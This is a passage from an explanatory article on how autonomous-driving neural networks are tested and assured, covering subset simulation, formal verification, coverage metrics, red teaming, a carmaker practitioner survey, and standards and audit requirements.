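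Subset simulation uses the same idea for very rare failures. It splits the path to each one into stages that are more likely than the failure itself. Suppose a car comes within 10 metres of the one ahead in 10% of ordinary scenarios, within 5 metres in 10% of those, and crashes in 10% of those. The probability of a crash is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. A few hundred runs at each stage can give a usable estimate, whereas a few hundred ordinary runs would probably contain no crash.

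*Accelerated Testing and Evaluation for Black-Box Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines subset simulation with a distribution of scenarios learned from real traffic. The resulting estimate applies only to traffic that resembles the recorded data, and only if the simulator behaves like the road. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at one carmaker already use similar techniques, but that the number of conditions that can vary seriously limits them.

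### Proving that the answer cannot change

A system can pass any number of tests and still fail on the next input. Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a given set changes a network's answer. Suppose a classifier labels an input "stop sign" rather than "yield" whenever the gap between their scores is positive. The gap is 3·ReLU(*x*) − 1, where *x* ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the gap is at least 3(0.4) − 1 = 0.2, and the label stays the same for every *x* in the range.

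If *x* could be as low as 0.2, the gap there would be −0.4, and a verification tool would return *x* = 0.2 as a counterexample. An engineer could examine this counterexample like any other failure.

The arithmetic gets harder when a ReLU may be either on or off within the set. Let the gap be 0.1 + ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.1), with *x* between −1 and 1. Taken separately, the first ReLU can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 0.9, so the gap seems able to fall to −0.8. But the two extremes need different values of *x*, and treating the ReLUs separately ignores this. The tool can recover the lost information by splitting the range at the points where a ReLU switches on:

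| Range of *x* | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.1 | *x* | 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 1 | *x* | *x* − 0.1 | 0.2 |

The gap is never below 0.1, so the label holds after all. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Good tools avoid most of the splits by computing tighter bounds first.

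Early verification tools could handle only small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi et al., 2017) noted that verification tools scaled poorly and usually worked only on certain kinds of network. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) still called formal verification "at least extremely difficult".

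Tools have since become much more powerful. In 2022 the annual verification competition VNN-COMP included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The properties to prove covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all of the image's 150,528 values. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. A larger permitted change leaves more ReLUs undecided, so a tool may succeed on a huge network when the change is tiny and fail on a much smaller network when the change is visible.

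A proof is also limited by the set of inputs it covers. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, regards a limit on the change to each pixel as a well-defined stand-in for the worst possible noise. A proof for that limit covers all noise within it, whether or not an attacker made it. It doesn't cover an overturned bus or a sign with stickers, whose pixels differ far more from the original photograph. A proof about a classifier also doesn't establish that a car using it will stop in time.

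### Measuring how much the tests covered

Evaluators cannot test or verify everything, so they want to measure how much they have covered. In ordinary software, they count the parts of the program that the tests have run, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. SafePlanner's tests ran 83.63% of the functions they were meant to cover and took 63.22% of the possible decisions. The count revealed that, in unprotected right turns at traffic lights, the stage in which the car creeps forward never ran, because the car's settings always made it fast enough to skip that stage.

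This reasoning doesn't apply to a neural network, which uses essentially the same calculation for every picture. Testers therefore count patterns of activity inside the network. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test picture. If one picture activates 600 of 1,000 neurons and a second activates 500, including 300 of the same ones, the coverage is 80%. Later measures count combinations of neurons or ranges of output.

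Researchers dispute whether higher coverage finds more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test pictures to raise neuron coverage. These pictures exposed fewer faults, looked less natural and led the networks to favour a few classes. One reason may be that a neuron can be active in both right and wrong answers. An upright bus and an overturned one might activate many of the same neurons, so a test set could have high coverage without including an overturned bus.

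Rossolini also notes that these measures have raised several concerns, but he still considers them a promising research subject. He instead uses them to monitor a network while it runs, which avoids having to decide when a test set is complete.

Evaluators can also cover the conditions outside the network. Dreossi and colleagues made 1,000 artificial pictures of a car on a country road, varying the conditions with a sequence designed to spread samples more evenly than chance would. They then mapped where two detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, did badly. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right, and YOLO had one for cars on the far left. An engineer can act on such a map more easily than on a percentage of neurons.

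The method becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. With ten values for each condition, three conditions give 1,000 combinations and ten conditions give 10 billion. Runs in the Foresee experiments averaged 22.5 seconds, and at that rate 10 billion runs would take about 7,000 years. So evaluators have to choose which conditions to vary, and a system may fail because of one they left out.

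### Teams that attack on purpose

People can notice conditions that a test program was never set up to vary. A red team is a group of experts who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They can combine methods, change their goal when an attack fails, and study a defence before trying to bypass it.

This last ability matters because, as Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) observe, adaptive attackers may get round any single defence published at the time they wrote. The three recommend combining several measures, including ordinary IT security around the network.

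A red team's results depend on what its members are allowed to do. Rossolini points out that an attacker who can digitally alter a vehicle's camera images does not need subtle changes and could simply insert invalid pixel values. He considers physical objects, such as printed patches, the more realistic threat to vehicles. A team that works only on image files may therefore find many weaknesses that nobody could exploit on the road.

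The US agency DARPA has a programme for such attacks called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled military systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, under operational conditions. The team is to use physical attacks such as adversarial patches, together with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA created the programme because researchers have demonstrated many attacks in laboratories but nobody knows how much risk they pose to systems in the field.

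A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows what an attacker needed to exploit it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the team may have lacked time, skill or access. Red teams also choose their attacks, so their success rate, like Foresee's, does not measure how often the system fails.

### What engineers at a carmaker thought

Song and colleagues asked practitioners at a long-established carmaker what they most needed from research on testing. The practitioners proposed 12 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions about end-to-end systems, in which a network turns sensor data more or less directly into driving, tied for first at 4.4. One was how this design affects testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. A question about the realism of simulations came next at 4.2.

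The researchers searched 1,389 papers and found 17 that addressed the top two questions. Sixteen generated difficult scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. They then showed all 17 papers to 21 practitioners, who found most of them useful but often doubted that the scenarios were realistic.

One example was MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to change the scene until the car breaks a requirement. The practitioners found its scenarios hard to interpret and thought that searching for violations such as speeding could produce implausible situations. They had similar doubts about another tool that tries to break several requirements at once. They also questioned whether a real camera would record anything like the output of UniAda, which adds a computed pattern to the pixels of a video.

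Some artificial attacks seemed realistic to the evaluators. They considered an adversarial T-shirt pattern highly relevant because they had seen ordinary clothing cause similar errors. When the clothing's colours blended into the background, the system partly or entirely missed the pedestrian. They also valued CCTest, which calculates the hardest situations that a car can still handle safely, because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit. ScenePilot looks for crashes near the same limit.

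Other objections were practical. Some methods chained so many tools together that they would be hard to fit into the company's process. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives, which a search program could not freely alter. The practitioners also wanted a common way to compare the methods.

The one paper on completeness, *SAFR-AV* (2023), selects recorded examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes and generates plausible variations of them. The practitioners liked this approach but still did not know how much coverage to aim for, how much was achievable, how to measure it, or how it related to safety. These views come from one company, whose practitioners judged the methods from short summaries without trying them.

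### What standards and audits ask

Standards mostly leave developers and assessors to decide how much testing is enough. The New Assessment/Test Method, guidance from the UN's vehicle regulation forum, combines a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, an audit of the developer's safety process, and monitoring after release. Combining these methods makes sense because each has limits. The guidance does not include explanations of individual decisions as a method.

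In early 2023, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, found that the main safety standards for road vehicles had no specific guidance for AI-based systems. Several documents then in preparation have since been published. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and validation of automated driving. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness.

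The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to resist errors and, where appropriate, adversarial examples. They must also be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The Act sets no minimum score for robustness or transparency, and these requirements do not yet apply. They will apply to most road vehicles only indirectly, when the EU takes them into account in its rules for approving vehicles.

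Alagarswamy and colleagues tested how an auditor might use requirements of this kind. With support from the BSI, they drew up 50 requirements and applied three of them to a network that classifies German traffic signs. The network passed a check that its training and test pictures were independent. Another requirement set a minimum performance for the worst case. They chose heavy rain as that case and 90% accuracy as the pass mark, but stressed that both choices were only examples. The network failed, classifying 79% of 2,580 pictures with simulated rain correctly. It also failed against a standard gradient attack on the pixels, with 21% accuracy.

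The remaining requirement was to explain the network's decisions, so that auditors could check whether they depended on the sign's symbol, colour or shape, as the designers intended. The auditors computed Grad-CAM maps for 60 pictures of each of the 43 kinds of sign. The maps were nearly always brightest at the centre of the picture, so the network passed.

That test was easy to pass because the pictures are cropped around the sign, so a map that highlights the centre will almost always highlight the sign, whatever the network has learned. The maps also did not show that rain would make more than a fifth of the answers wrong. A stricter audit could include maps for the rainy pictures that the network misclassified. It could also replace the background behind each sign and check that the label stays the same, which would directly test whether the network works as the designers intended, without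 needing a map.
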